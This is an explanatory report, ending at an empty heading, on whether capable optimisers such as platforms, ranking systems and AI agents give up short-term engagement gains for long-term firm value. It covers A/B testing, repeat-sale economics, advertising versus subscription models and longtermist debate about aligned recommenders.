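# Short-term engagement metrics and long-term firm value: would a capable optimiser give up quick gains?

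## What is being optimised, by whom and over what period

Companies that run search engines, social networks, video sites and chatbots change their products constantly. They judge most changes by what users do over the next few days, such as how often they click, how long they watch and whether they press a thumbs-up button. But the companies' owners earn their return over years, and a change that brings more clicks this week may annoy users enough that fewer of them still use the product next year.

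According to one argument, applied both to firms and to artificial intelligence, a capable enough optimiser would give up the quick gains from exploiting users because exploiting them reduces what it can gain later. An optimiser is anything that selects actions by their score on some objective, so a company or a piece of software can be one. Whether the argument is right depends heavily on which optimiser is meant, what goes into its score and how far into the future the score extends.

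### One change, from idea to launch

Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) describe an advertising experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below to the title. The idea got a low priority and sat in a backlog for more than six months, until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. He ran an A/B test in which randomly chosen users saw the new layout while others saw the old one, and the system logged clicks and revenue for both groups. Within hours an automatic alert flagged the revenue as suspiciously high, but the increase was real. Bing's revenue rose by 12%, at the time worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, and the result held up when the company repeated the experiment.

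Most changes are less striking than this one but go through the same process. A team has a target; at Bing, many projects had incentives to raise the search engine's share of all queries and its revenue per search. Someone proposes a change, a test of perhaps a week or two compares users with and without it, and the team decides using an agreed measure, known as the overall evaluation criterion. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say that this criterion must be measurable within the length of the test and that people must have reason to believe that raising it causes long-run success. They reject profit as a criterion because a firm can increase it for a fortnight by raising prices. Bing's criterion balances revenue against indicators of user experience, such as the number of sessions per user, so that a team cannot score well just by filling the page with ads. The longer headlines did not significantly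 harm those other measures, which is the main reason to count them as a real improvement.

It is hard to predict effects over years from a test that lasts a fortnight. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later. The participants agreed unanimously that platforms give priority to long-term business outcomes, and that ordinary tests end too soon to measure them. The first claim rests on the word of the participants, many of whom work for the platforms, while the second follows from the length of the tests. They also agreed that test results are only one input into a launch decision, alongside judgements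 about drawbacks and benefits that the metrics miss.

### Engagement, retention, firm value and welfare

In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define engagement, the quick signal, as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or some minutes of watching. Retention is the user's choice to come back to the service, which companies measure by daily or monthly active users or by sessions.

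Long-run firm value is the sum of a firm's future profits, with later profits counting for less. Amazon tells investors that it puts "maximizing the present value of future cash flows" ahead of how its accounts look when the two conflict. In its letter to shareowners for 2020, Amazon described share prices as a prediction of these discounted cash flows.

User welfare is how much better or worse off people are for using the product, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ties it to what users want on reflection and for their future, rather than what they choose in the moment. On this view, a platform fails its users when a meaningful number of them regret their time on it or report a loss of self-control.

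These quantities often rise and fall together, which makes them easy to confuse, but they diverged when a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe the case in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, and Bing's teams were trying to increase both. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better next to bad results.

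To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

Queries per session is an ambiguous measure of engagement, since a high number may mean that people are struggling and a low one that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues want it to fall, provided that users still complete their task. They want sessions per user, a measure of retention, to rise, because satisfied people return. The remaining factor, users per month, matters most for the future of the business, but an A/B test cannot measure it because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Kohavi and colleagues expected users given bad results to drift to competitors, as shoppers do when a store raises its prices, but they reasoned this about the long run and had not measured it in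 the buggy experiment.

Retention can also improve while engagement falls. If a search engine gets the answer right at the first attempt, for example, its users search less and return more. Even when engagement and retention are correlated, that doesn't establish that raising one would raise the other. Kohavi, Tang and Xu note that Microsoft Office 365 customers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also stay longer.

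Firm value depends on more than retention. It can fall if advertisers leave, even when every user stays, and it can rise despite the loss of some users if those who remain pay more. Cunningham and colleagues list advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press among the reasons platforms care about the quality of what they show, apart from its effect on retention.

The difference between firm value and welfare matters most for the rest of this report. Someone may open an app every day for ten years and regret most of the hours, yet bring in advertising money throughout. Conversely, a language course that works benefits its students but loses them as customers once they have learned the language. Amazon says it firmly believes that the long-term interests of shareholders and customers are tightly linked. That may be true in online retail, but it depends on how that particular market works.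 The fact that a firm protects its own long-run value does not show that it protects anyone else's welfare.

### Who or what does the optimising

"Platforms maximise engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective. The top level consists of goals for a company or team, such as daily users or revenue. The second consists of team goals that run for six to twelve months, which a company checks against a holdout, a group of users who do not receive the new features. The third consists of the criteria for launching a single change after a week or two, and the fourth consists of the terms in the formula that ranks items on the screen. A company can pursue daily users at the top level and predicted clicks at the bottom without contradiction.

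Most people picture the firm and its leaders as the optimiser. Leaders usually track business outcomes by the quarter or the year, but outsiders often cannot tell which outcomes they are aiming for. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in a lawsuit over harm to young users. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026), in *Takeaways*, report that the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2022 document with "milestones" for Instagram, in which average use grew from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these were goals and said that he wanted a product with long-term appeal. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a forecast and a target can look identical on paper, and what staff are rewarded for depends on which it is.

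The process of testing and launching changes is also an optimiser, even if nobody intends its overall result. A large platform runs tens of thousands of tests a year and keeps the changes that score well. If the score mainly reflects gains over two weeks, the product will drift towards whatever produces them, even under patient leaders.

The ranking algorithm works on a smaller scale still. When the social network X released its code in January 2026, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* described a system that predicts the probability of 15 different user actions for each post, including welcome ones (likes, replies, reposts) and unwelcome ones (blocks, mutes, reports). The system combines these probabilities into a weighted score. Such a formula accounts for long-term effects only to the extent that the people who set the weights have built them in. According to Cunningham and colleagues,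 platforms often want the weights that would maximise long-term retention but have no agreed method for finding them.

Some newer rankers use reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward. Over many rounds, training adjusts the system towards actions that lead to a larger total reward. The designers choose what earns reward and the period over which it is totalled, so the same method can produce a system that optimises for the next click or for results over the next month.

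YouTube has handed part of the work of designing its recommender to AI agents, programs built on large language models that plan and carry out tasks on their own. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a ranking model learns to maximise a reward computed from what users do within a session. In the outer loop, agents built on Google's Gemini models propose changes to the ranking model, including its reward, and select which to try on live users. The outer loop uses business metrics that arrive days or weeks later. Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is needed because a model can get better at a badly defined reward and leave users worse off. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results at the end.

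In one case an agent rewrote the reward to include a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, and a site-wide metric, not named in the published results, rose by 0.05%. Wang and colleagues describe their goal in three ways, as long-term user satisfaction, long-term user engagement and "north star" business metrics, but these are different things.

In other deployments, people keep more control. In the *AutoLR* (2026) deployment, an agent takes a request from first research to a finished candidate, but engineers choose which candidates enter an A/B test and human reviewers decide whether to launch. In *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026), agents at Meta proposed, built and trained changes to search ranking under human oversight, and the best model raised search volume by 0.23% in a large test. The Bing bug is a reason to ask why people searched more. In all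 these cases the agents work towards metrics that somebody else chose, which makes them very different from an agent that ran a whole business and was scored over years.

### Discounting and the two policies

An optimiser's horizon is how far ahead it counts the consequences of its actions. Within that horizon, later gains usually count for less, because the owners can't use the money until it arrives and it may never arrive. Discounting multiplies each gain by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. With a monthly factor of 0.9, $100 due in a month counts as $90 today, and $100 due in two months counts as $81.

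Suppose a firm can run its product in two ways. Policy A exploits users and earns 110 in the first month, but its earnings then shrink by 2% a month as people tire of the product and leave. Policy B treats users better and earns 100 every month.

| Month | A, that month | A, total so far | B, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 110.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 101.5 | 528.4 | 500 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 627.9 | 600 |
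| 10 | 91.7 | 1,006.1 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 89.9 | 1,096.0 | 1,100 |

A leads B by about 10% in a two-week test, so a team that relies on the test launches A. From the sixth month A earns less than B, but its cumulative earnings stay ahead for ten months. A manager whose bonus depends on the half-year total would choose A and believe it was the right choice.

For an owner who counts all future months with a monthly discount factor d, the two policies are worth

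A = 110 / (1 − 0.98d)  and  B = 100 / (1 − d)

and B is worth more whenever d is above 10/12, or about 0.83. That is a very low bar. Someone with a monthly factor of 0.83 values a dollar due in a year at roughly 11 cents. A firm that discounts at 10% a year has a monthly factor of about 0.992, and for that firm B is worth more than three times as much as A. So the owners' impatience does not explain the choice of A here. The length of the test does.

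The result depends on the invented numbers, though. If A lost only 0.05% of users a month instead of 2%, the firm that discounts at 10% a year would do better to stick with A indefinitely. The example also assumes that users who leave stay away. If they came back as soon as the firm switched to B, it could run A for five months first and keep the extra money.

### The conditions of the claim

The claim that a capable optimiser gives up quick gains needs four conditions to hold at once:

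1. The optimiser's score counts the long run. A ranking formula made of predicted clicks fails here, however accurate the predictions are.
2. The optimiser can foresee the damage. Somebody at the firm has to know about the 2% a month, which a two-week test will hardly reveal. Greater capability bears most directly on this condition.
3. It is free to act on what it foresees. An engineer may expect the losses and still have a quarterly target to meet.
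4. It loses more by exploiting users than it gains. At a loss of 2% a month policy A is a mistake. At 0.05% it is a sound plan for the firm, and better foresight would only confirm it.

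## The view that a capable optimiser protects its long-run position

On this view, a firm that exploits its users is usually mistaken about its own interests. Greg Linden writes in *Book excerpt* (2024), a passage from drafts of his book on algorithms and misinformation, that "companies make more money if they focus on long-term customer satisfaction and retention." Newspapers are an older example. An editor could sell more copies tomorrow with a thrilling false headline, but readers who feel cheated buy fewer papers afterwards.

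According to this view, users whom a service exploits eventually notice, and then they leave, use it less or stop trusting what it shows them. The firm loses more from this than it gained by exploiting them. An optimiser that is good at predicting consequences will predict this loss, and a better one will predict it sooner and more accurately. A good enough optimiser therefore does not exploit users, provided that it takes its future gains into account and is free to act on its predictions.

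Much of this argument's appeal is that it doesn't require the optimiser to care about anyone, so it applies to both a greedy company and indifferent software. But greater capability mainly improves the optimiser's predictions of long-term effects, and a more capable firm might also use that capability to keep users from noticing harm.

### The economics of repeat sales

Economists have studied the second step, the comparison of gain and loss, for decades. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces, such as how a hamburger will taste. The customer can't check the quality before paying, so the seller can deliver a product that costs less to make and keep the savings. The managers in their model maximise wealth and "place no value on honesty per se". They also assume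 that customers share information freely, so by the next period everyone knows about the cheating and nobody trusts that firm's promises again.

Even this severe punishment may not be enough. Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost of making the good product, so an honest firm earns nothing extra on future sales and has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers who understand this pay only for the quality they can verify in advance, and the better product disappears from the market. Klein and Leffler propose a price high enough above cost that the future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. The higher price also increases that gain, but a cheat collects it for only one period, while an honest firm collects it indefinitely. They calculate that at an interest rate of 5%, such a price exists unless cheating would lead a firm to expand its output by more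 than 20 times what it would otherwise produce.

New firms compete for a share of those profits by spending on things they cannot resell, such as signs, logos and fitted carpets, until the extra profit only just covers the spending. Klein and Leffler compare these investments to collateral, because the firm loses their value if its customers leave. On their account, a valuable brand gives customers some reason to trust a firm they have no other way to check.

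A simplified version of the condition is enough here. Suppose that a seller earns a profit of p each period and could take a one-off gain of G by cheating. Cheating costs it a share q of its future business, starting in the next period, and its discount factor is δ. The lost profit is then worth qpδ + qpδ² + qpδ³ and so on, which adds up to qpδ/(1 − δ). The seller refrains if

q · p · δ / (1 − δ) ≥ G

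With p = 10 and G = 60, the seller could gain six periods' profit at once by cheating. Its choice depends on how much business it would lose and how patient it is.

| Share of future business lost (q) | Lowest δ at which the seller refrains | Same limit as a discount rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 16.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 3.3% |

If a period is a year, the gain from cheating is worth six years' profit. A firm that discounts at 10% a year then keeps its promise if cheating would lose it all its customers, but cheats if it would lose only a fifth of them. If a period is a month, the gain is worth only six months' profit, and the same firm keeps its promise even if cheating would lose it only about 5% of its business. Klein and Leffler likewise find that cheating is less of a problem when customers buy again soon. A service that people open every day therefore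 looks safe, but only if they can tell within days that something is wrong.

The condition also assumes that the gain is a single payment. But a platform that shows more ads earns extra every month until its users have gone, so G is larger when they leave more slowly.

### Three ways to attack the condition

Klein and Leffler assume that every customer hears about the cheating and stops buying the promised quality, so q equals 1. They acknowledge that cheating is more profitable if customers forget, or if new customers who know nothing keep arriving. It is also more profitable if customers can't tell which firm is to blame, because the damage spreads over the whole industry. Someone fed up with misleading posts may well conclude that social media is bad in general and use less of it, so the worst offender bears only part of the loss. Some users also know which firm is to blame but stay because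 their friends are there.

Other objections concern δ. A higher interest rate makes future profits worth less, so it takes a larger profit margin to keep a seller honest. The extreme case is a firm that will close on a date everyone knows. In its last period it has no later sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who foresee this refuse to pay for quality. The same reasoning then applies to the period before, and so on back until no honest sales remain. Klein and Leffler point out that this collapse depends on a known date. If customers know only that the firm will close one day, the prospect of future business can still keep it honest. A manager who knows that she will change jobs in the spring has the same incentive to cheat as a firm with a known closing date, even if her firm expects to last for decades.

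A firm that expects demand to grow, however, has more to lose than its current profit suggests, so a smaller profit margin is enough to keep it honest. This favours the optimistic view for young companies, whose profits lie mostly in the future.

The last kind of objection is that cheating would be costly but the firm may not know it. Suppose that a period is a year, the discount rate is 10% and cheating would lose the firm all its customers. The future profits are worth 100, so cheating to gain 60 leaves the firm 40 worse off. But if its managers believe that only a fifth of customers would leave, they put the loss at 20 and cheat. A more capable optimiser overcomes this objection more clearly than the others. Defenders of the view also usually have this objection in mind when they explain why firms exploit users today.

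### What the leaders of platforms want

The condition applies only to a firm whose leaders care about later periods, so their aims matter. In 2023, an economist with inside experience of social media ranking said that leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get more of it. He said they would even accept a substantial short-term fall in daily users if someone could show with confidence that the number would be higher later.

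According to the same account, many teams have targets for clicks and comments mainly because these are easier to measure. Engagement and retention usually move together, so the company's real priority shows only when the two conflict. One piece of public evidence supports the claim about leaders. Most listed platforms report only one non-financial figure in their quarterly results, the number of active users, and the economist knew of none that reports total engagement.

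This is one person's description, though it agrees with what participants in the workshop summarised by Sigerson and colleagues said about their own companies. It is good evidence that leaders would like to protect the long run, but weaker evidence that they do so, because of the words "with confidence". A gain in clicks shows up in a test within a fortnight, while a gain in retention two years away needs somebody to argue for it. If leaders demand the same level of proof for both, they will usually choose the short-run gain, even in a company where everyone prefers the long run.

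### Executives who do not know what they are losing

Linden goes further and argues that many executives are unknowingly hurting their own companies by rewarding teams for simple measures, such as engagement, that don't show the harm. In an earlier post, *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), he concluded that most websites show more ads than would maximise their long-term profit, because most tests end too early to detect people ignoring the ads or staying away. He was generalising from one company, Google, which found that it earned more in the long run by showing fewer ads.

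His most detailed example comes from an interview with Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube. The company asked viewers about the biggest problem with their home page, and they most often complained that it recommended too many videos they had already watched. When YouTube recommended fewer of these in experiments, people watched fewer videos from the home page but more on YouTube as a whole, and the gain grew over several months. A team whose only target was viewing from the home page would have rejected the change, as much because it measured too small a part of the site as because it measured too short a period. The experiments measured how much people watched, so they don't show whether people were glad they did.

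Netflix fits the argument better because its income depends directly on members staying. Linden quotes its researchers as saying that they test changes for two to six months and that, over years of work on recommendations, they have cut the cancellation rate by several percentage points. They say a better service persuades members who were "on the fence" to stay. The repeat-sale condition holds here, but it gives Netflix no reason to please members who would never cancel, however badly the service treated them.

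Linden concludes that all companies can fix their algorithms and will make more money if they do. His examples don't support so general a claim, because they come from companies describing their own successes. A company that had found exploitation profitable over five years would have little reason to say so. He also offers no direct evidence of what executives know. A platform might keep showing people misleading posts out of ignorance, or because a careful internal study found that few users leave because of them. Better measurement should change what such firms do if Linden is right, but it will change very little if they already have the results of such a study.

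### Subscriptions and advertising

How a firm charges affects what it loses when users are unhappy. Advertisers pay for attention, so every extra minute of use can bring in money for a service funded by ads. A subscriber typically pays the same fee for ten minutes a month as for ten hours, and the ten hours cost a chatbot company more in computing. A subscription business therefore depends on people thinking the service is worth paying for again next month.

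Many critics of social media make the first half of this argument. Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman (2024), for instance, hold that advertising incentives often bring platforms into conflict with their users and the public. An employee who works on Netflix's recommendations makes the second half in a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*. He writes that Netflix has a financial incentive "to optimize for subscriptions, not viewing", and so ought to serve what people want, but only if people spend their money on what they really want. Vendrov and Nixon themselves think that recommenders serving users' values are inevitable once they are profitable.

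In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic applies the argument to chatbots. It says ads would give it a reason to increase how long people spend with its chatbot Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts, so the argument favours its business model, but the company concedes that forgoing ads has drawbacks and that it may reconsider. It also counts frequent return visits among the things a company might wrongly pursue, so by its account retention does not prove that users are well served.

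Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, treat the choice as a repeat-sale problem. Each time a non-subscriber asks a question, the company can attach an ad to the answer for immediate revenue, which corresponds to G, or leave it out. Answers without ads make the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive users away. The best policy is to show an ad only when its immediate revenue exceeds the long-run value of leaving it out. Companies show fewer ads when they have a higher discount factor or stronger rivals.

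In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, with a discount factor of 0.95, showing ads every time brought in money early but left the company with fewer users and subscribers. A policy based on only the next step also gave too little weight to the future. Switching to ad-free answers later did not recover what the company would have gained by offering them from the start. These results illustrate the reasoning but are not evidence about real people, because the model assumes that ads wear users down and that those who leave never return. The result about rivals needs a further assumption about how competition affects the long-run value of ad-free answers. Even under all these assumptions, the best policy is to keep showing ads to the users who mind them least, on the questions that earn the most.

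In other models, ad revenue can weaken the incentive to make a good product. In *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a platform that earns more per ad invests less in the quality of its content. In an example with one item and one ad, the best level of quality falls to zero once ad revenue passes a certain point. The platform also offers the item to more people as ad revenue rises, and this wider reach is the main argument for advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that ad revenue can make it profitable to provide a useful chatbot to people who would get nothing useful with subscriptions alone. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) gives wider access as a reason for testing ads.

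OpenAI also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Reece (2026) quotes the promise in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT* and doubts that it will be easy to keep once ads bring in money. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that its pilot had not affected measures of consumer trust. If that is right, q may be small for ads of this kind, and a far-sighted company would have less reason to hold back. But OpenAI chose the measures, and a pilot a few weeks old can't show whether people will leave over two years.

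A capable firm won't necessarily choose subscriptions, even if they do bring it closer to its users. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, model a platform that can charge a fee or show ads to two kinds of users. Sophisticated users judge ads correctly, while naive users underestimate how often an ad makes a product look good when it is wrong for them. Unless the naive users' beliefs are nearly correct, the most profitable plan in the basic model is a free service with heavy advertising. The naive users buy too much, the seller raises its price in response, and both groups end up worse off than if the platform did not exist.

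Competition between platforms does not reliably solve the problem, because naive users overvalue the ads. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider naive users who gradually learn from bad purchases, which is the first step of the argument for restraint. This learning makes the ad-heavy plan less likely and reduces the harm, but does not remove the main cause of the harm.

Subscriptions have problems too. Someone who has forgotten to cancel pays as much as a satisfied customer and costs less to serve. A subscription business may also keep pursuing engagement. Netflix's researchers say they build their algorithms to maximise "medium-term engagement" as well as retention. The case for subscriptions is strongest when customers look at the bill, can judge what they got for it and can easily leave.

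### What the view does not claim

This argument does not require the firm's interests to match its users', because the repeat-sale condition counts a harm only if it loses the firm business. According to the 2023 insider account, reducing clickbait, scams and other low-quality posts typically helps retention, but reducing abuse, hate speech and fiercely partisan politics often hurts it. A platform that cared only about keeping users would therefore clean up the first kind of content and keep much of the second. Surveys suggest that users often like some of the second kind, so more of it does not always harm them. Platforms do restrict it, partly out of a sense of duty and partly under outside pressure.

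One can also hold this view without believing that today's firms are capable enough to follow their own long-run interest. A company can be extremely good at predicting the next click and still have little idea what will happen to its users over three years. The same insider says Facebook was slow to deal with low-quality posts partly because predicting clicks is a well-defined technical problem that engineers have solved well before, whereas judging quality is open-ended and hard to check. Some engineers also argued that clicks reveal what users want and that ranking posts by anything else is paternalistic.

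This second concession protects the view from many counterexamples, perhaps too many. If every case of exploitation is taken to show that the firm was not yet capable enough, no observation could count against the view. A fair test needs a firm that has measured the long-run cost of exploiting its users and whose leaders are free to act on the result. If such a firm keeps exploiting them because the measured cost is smaller than the gain, the mistake is in the claim that exploitation costs more than it earns.

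## How longtermists have used the argument

A philanthropist who wants to do as much good as possible with limited money and research time has to choose which problems to work on. If firms will stop exploiting their users because stopping is more profitable, the philanthropist can probably leave that problem to the firms and work on something else. Many people who have reasoned this way are longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and so use "long term" to mean a much longer period than firms do.

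### Two meanings of "long-term"

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe longtermism as the view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. They defend the stronger thesis that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They define the far future as starting at a surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now, and observe that pundits who take a "long-term" view usually mean the next five or ten years.

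A patient firm has more in common with the pundit. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a gain 30 years away counts for about 6% of its size, and a gain 100 years away for less than 0.01%. If a firm earned the same profit every year forever, the first eight years would make up more than half of its present value. Discounting makes sense for the firm because it could invest money received today, but that reason does not apply to people's lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

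A lower discount rate would not make a firm's goals match those of longtermists. At 1% a year, a gain 100 years away still counts for 37% of its size, but the gain the firm counts is in its own profits. Longtermists count the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and one of the more cautious scenarios in Greaves and MacAskill's paper has about 100 trillion people still to come. The repeat-sale condition restrains a seller through the threat of losing customers, and people who are not yet born cannot take their business elsewhere.

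### Why recommenders are not already aligned

Vendrov and Nixon published their essay in May 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. They call a recommender aligned if it serves what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate, rather than what they want in the moment.

Vendrov and Nixon ask why companies had not already built such recommenders if they would be so good for users. They appeal to the efficient market hypothesis, which in their version implies that nobody leaves a huge amount of economic value unclaimed. So at least one of three things must be true: aligned recommenders are not worth much money, they are extremely difficult and expensive to build, or the solution is a public good, in which case each company invests too little because rivals could use the research without paying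 for it.

Vendrov and Nixon choose a combination of difficulty and the public-good problem. Their main analogy is AlexNet, the program that popularised a powerful method of recognising images. Google neither invented it nor paid for it, but quickly invested heavily once it existed. Vendrov and Nixon similarly expect companies and investors to pour money and talent into aligned recommenders once there is enough evidence that they are practical and profitable. They therefore call aligned recommenders inevitable and ask only how much sooner outsiders could bring them about.

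Their median estimate is that a research field of 10 to 30 people working for three to five years could bring the threshold three years closer. In the most optimistic case, a single paper or prototype brings it five years closer, and in the most pessimistic case, extra effort achieves nothing. They also see about a 30% chance that their whole model is wrong in a way that dramatically undermines the analysis.

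Adoption is "inevitable" only if aligned recommenders are worth a lot of money to the companies that would run them, and the AlexNet analogy does not establish that. Better image recognition improved products without threatening Google's revenue, whereas a recommender that people endorse on reflection might show them fewer videos and therefore fewer ads. If so, more research would produce a method that companies with large audiences don't want to use.

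Vendrov defended their choice in the discussion below the essay. He believed that most companies would adopt a robust, well-validated measure of user value even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth or revenue. He cited Twitter's call for research on measuring the "health" of its conversations, and Facebook's decision to demote news, as evidence. But a call for research commits a company to very little, and Facebook may have had other reasons to show less news. In the same comment, Vendrov explained why Facebook has no switch for turning off inflammatory political posts. He thought that almost nobody would use it, so it would not change any metric the company tracks, and no engineer has an incentive to build it. He also thought that users would not trust such a switch to work.

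Later writers, including the Knight-Georgetown Institute in *Better Feeds* (2025), put more weight on the companies' incentives. *Design Sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation with longtermist aims, proposes feeds that people would still be happy about weeks later. The system would ask users after a few days which items had been worthwhile, and combine their answers with occasional interviews and other data. Forethought treats advertising incentives as a key challenge, and expects existing platforms to resist add-ons that filter their feeds, because the add-ons would hurt revenue "at least temporarily".

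Forethought still hopes that users will prefer aligned systems on reflection and that platforms will change if they start to lose their audience. This is weaker than claiming that the change is inevitable, since someone outside the platforms has to build an aligned rival first.

In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, a reply to Forethought, the engineer Griffith gives a counterexample to the claim that technical difficulty is the main obstacle. He recalls building a recommendation page for a job site about twelve years earlier, using a simple method that showed people the jobs viewed by others with similar interests. He says it worked because employers paid for the site and wanted good matches as much as the applicants did. On a dating app, by contrast, the users pay, and they stop paying when they find a perfect match.

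Even at the job site, the recommendation page for a while drew so many visitors away from the money-earning search page that the company lost thousands of dollars a day. Griffith relies on his own recollection rather than data, and a job site has an unusually clear measure of success. His case shows that an old method can be good enough when the paying customer wants the right result, but not that it would be good enough for a news feed.

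### What outside effort would add

If Vendrov and Nixon are right that the problem will inevitably be solved, outsiders who work on recommenders can only change when that happens. Solving it sooner can still be valuable. Vendrov and Nixon estimate that people spend about 100 million person-years every year on services such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, and assume that aligned recommenders would improve this time by 1%. On these figures, not having aligned recommenders loses a million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) annually, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Solving the problem three years sooner would save 3 million QALYs. The work would take 30 to 150 person-years, so each researcher would save 20,000 to 100,000 QALYs per year of work.

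On those numbers, speed alone would be very good value, but the result depends on the 1% figure, which is an assumption. Vendrov had "very low confidence" that the priority scores he computed from such figures were meaningful.

For a longtermist, the larger difficulty is that these benefits stop after three years, when the companies would have solved the problem anyway. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time and measures the value of changing the future as the area between the old curve and the new one. Three years of better recommenders add an area worth 3 million QALYs, after which the curves meet again. If humanity lasts another 200,000 years, a permanent improvement worth 15 QALYs a year would add as much.

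Faster progress could also have lasting effects, but it is hard to know whether they would be good or bad. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the value of advancing progress in general depends on whether this also brings forward the end of humanity. He suggests either learning more about that connection or favouring some kinds of progress over others.

Vendrov and Nixon's strongest argument for working on recommenders was instead that it would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that could match people across most kinds of thinking. Both problems involve learning from scarce feedback what people value and resisting manipulation by hostile outsiders. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1% and 10% of the AGI alignment problem. On a logarithmic scale of importance, they scored the direct harm from recommenders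 at 20 to 23 and the indirect effect on AI risk at 23 to 26.

They acknowledge that inevitability is the most serious objection to this argument too. If companies will align recommenders anyway, the lessons for AGI will also come, and altruists should work on the parts of the problem that nobody will pay for. Aligning recommenders sooner would then matter mainly if it produced those lessons before AGI arrived. Gaining three years could be decisive or make no difference at all.

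If the companies' incentives are bad, outside research could even do harm. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a method for reducing anger in a feed can also increase it, and that companies could use a better understanding of people's goals to build more addictive products.

### Is there a problem, and could anyone measure it?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether there was a clear problem to solve. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, he reviewed the four links they offered as evidence of harm. Two were to news articles, which he did not trust. The third was to a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity that did not single out recommenders. Shah was not convinced that recommenders were harmless, but he argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody can be confident that a given change will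 do more good than harm.

He gave examples of well-meant changes that could go wrong. A company might train its system on users' considered judgements but collect them from the wrong people, spoiling the service for everyone who wanted some mindless fun. Or it might let users describe the content they want in plain language, and they would ask for proof that their political opponents are terrible.

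Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff. He expected them to have an advantage only if the companies' incentives departed from what is good for people. Vendrov and Nixon can answer that underinvestment in a public good is such a departure. But this answer applies only to the research, because in their model companies adopt a method for profit once it exists, and altruists then have nothing to add.

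Another commenter saw more opportunity for altruists inside the companies. He suggested persuading decision-makers that pursuing only time spent and daily users hurts the company in the long run. This uses the argument for restraint to support advocacy rather than research.

The Netflix engineer mentioned earlier raised a more basic objection, which was that he did not know what "aligned" meant. People surely prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection, so by that standard the system is already aligned. Without a way to measure a more demanding standard, he could not tell whether his team was making progress. Asking people is of limited help, because few users give ratings, and those who ask for uplifting documentaries may go on to watch crime shows. He also did not know how to interpret the result if a service gave people what they said they wanted and more of them cancelled.

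Another reader proposed a minimum standard: a system is aligned if its users are better off because it exists. He had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they made him spend more time on the site than he wanted. The standard is reasonable, but it includes no way to check whether a system meets it.

Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell give a partial answer in *What are you optimizing for?* They collected cases in which companies had changed real recommenders to serve values such as well-being, diversity and factual accuracy. The companies usually had people label examples, then trained software to recognise similar ones. This worked for a variety of issues, so the engineer's problem is not hopeless. But companies handled one issue at a time and seldom involved users, so they still lack a general measure of the kind Vendrov expected them to adopt.

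In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay accepting Shah's point about evidence. They called the evidence for concrete harms directly due to recommenders "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument does not strongly depend on it. This is true of their argument about AGI, since engineers could learn useful lessons from recommenders that harm nobody, but less true of their prediction that companies will act. If current recommenders do little harm, few users are leaving because of them, and a company has less to gain by replacing them. The prediction would then depend on aligned recommenders being so much better that they attract new users or revenue.

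### From patient firms to the far future

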